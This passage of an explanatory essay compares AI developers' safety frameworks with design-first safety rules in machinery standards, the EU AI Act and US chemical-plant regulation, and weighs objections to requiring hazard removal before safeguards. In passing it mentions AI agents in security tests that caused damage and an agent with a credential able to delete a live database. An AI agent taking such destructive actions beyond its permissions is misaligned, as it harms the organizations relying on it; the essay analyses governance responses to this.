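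Both companies have made their written promises more dependent on what their competitors do. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. It now argues that if a careful company pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic loosened its commitment in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged had "not yet arisen". Its board and an independent trust must approve the Risk Report if comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead.

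OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not cite this clause in announcing Astra's release.

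Such clauses make a company more likely to deploy a model even if its safeguards are weak. That weakens the licensing claim, but it also makes the frameworks less reliable at preventing unsafe releases.

### Rules that put design first

Machine builders work under a stricter order. ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery, sets out three steps:

1. Eliminate hazards or reduce the risk through the design itself, for example by limiting a moving part's force so that it can't crush a hand.
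2. Put guards and protective devices around the hazards that remain.
3. Warn users about whatever risk is left, and tell them how to deal with it.

After each step, the designer checks whether the risk is low enough and whether the change has created a new hazard. The standard is voluntary, but European machinery law sets out the same order. Engineers rank the steps this way because guards fail and people ignore warnings.

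For the booking company, withholding the database credential belongs to the first step, and the monitor belongs to the second. An instruction telling the agent never to delete live data is most like a warning sign, so it belongs to the third. Under the standard's logic, the company couldn't rely on that instruction if it could reasonably have withheld the credential.

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act applies a similar order to AI. The provider of a high-risk system has to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". It then adds controls for risks it can't eliminate, and gives information and, where appropriate, training to the organizations that use the system. Because the provider can satisfy the first step by reducing a risk instead of eliminating it, it could argue that a filter built into the product counts as design.

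The article also doesn't cover most of the AI systems discussed so far. "High-risk" refers mainly to listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A coding agent with access to a company's database wouldn't normally qualify. Separate rules for general-purpose models require developers of the most capable ones to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but not to try removal first. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, the stage at which the agents in the security tests caused damage.

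The timetable also limits Article 9(5). The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but European lawmakers have since moved to postpone it to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the later timetable, Article 9(5) doesn't bind anyone yet.

American chemical plants have had even less certainty. In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required refineries, chemical manufacturers and paper mills with particularly hazardous processes to analyze safer alternatives. It repealed the requirement in 2019, before any plant had to comply. In 2024 the EPA restored it for refineries and chemical manufacturers, and required them to consider inherent measures first, then passive, active and procedural ones. Some plants, including those with a recent accident, would also have to adopt at least one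 passive measure or something equivalent, where practicable.

Under the 2024 rule, plants have until May 2027 to comply. But the EPA announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and in early 2026 it proposed cutting back the requirement to analyze alternatives. The federal government has therefore adopted such a requirement twice without ever putting it into effect, and there is no national record of whether it prevents accidents. Some states and counties have gone further. California's 2017 refinery rules, for example, require companies to use inherent safety measures to the greatest extent feasible.

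### Objections to a removal-first rule

A company that wants to keep a hazard can usually find a reason why removing it isn't feasible. California's definition of "feasible" includes economic, environmental, legal, social and technological factors, which leaves room for almost any conclusion. Supporters of removal-first rules can reply that "sufficiently minimize" is no more precise. Courts have also long applied such standards. Since 1949, British judges have held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

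Outsiders can also check a written explanation. Railway, for example, would have struggled to justify delaying deletions made on its dashboard but not those made through its API. Such checks work less well for a general-purpose model, because there may be no comparable product that has already removed the hazard.

Chemical companies have also objected that regulators don't understand each process well enough to redesign it, and that an imposed change could create new dangers. Regulators would find AI even harder to understand, since developers replace their models every few months. Supporters mostly answer that the company should do the analysis and the regulator should check that it considered the known alternatives. The EPA's rules largely took this approach, but companies may produce the paperwork and change nothing. Better-informed inspectors would help. Anthropic's chief executive reports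 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's. They could plausibly judge whether a test needed an internet connection.

Only the objection from competition has changed developers' policies. If one company gives up a valuable ability and its competitors don't, it may lose customers without making the world any safer. This is a serious problem when removing a hazard makes the model less useful, as when a developer leaves useful but dangerous knowledge out of a general-purpose model. It is a weak reason to keep a hazard that customers never see. Few would switch suppliers because OpenAI trains its models offline or because an agent's credential can't delete a database.

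Investors may not punish caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

For expensive removals, supporters want a law that binds every developer. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that outside bodies should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, and that countries should coordinate their standards. Amodei thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. As he lists them, none of these principles would specifically require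 a developer to consider removing a hazard before adding safeguards against it.
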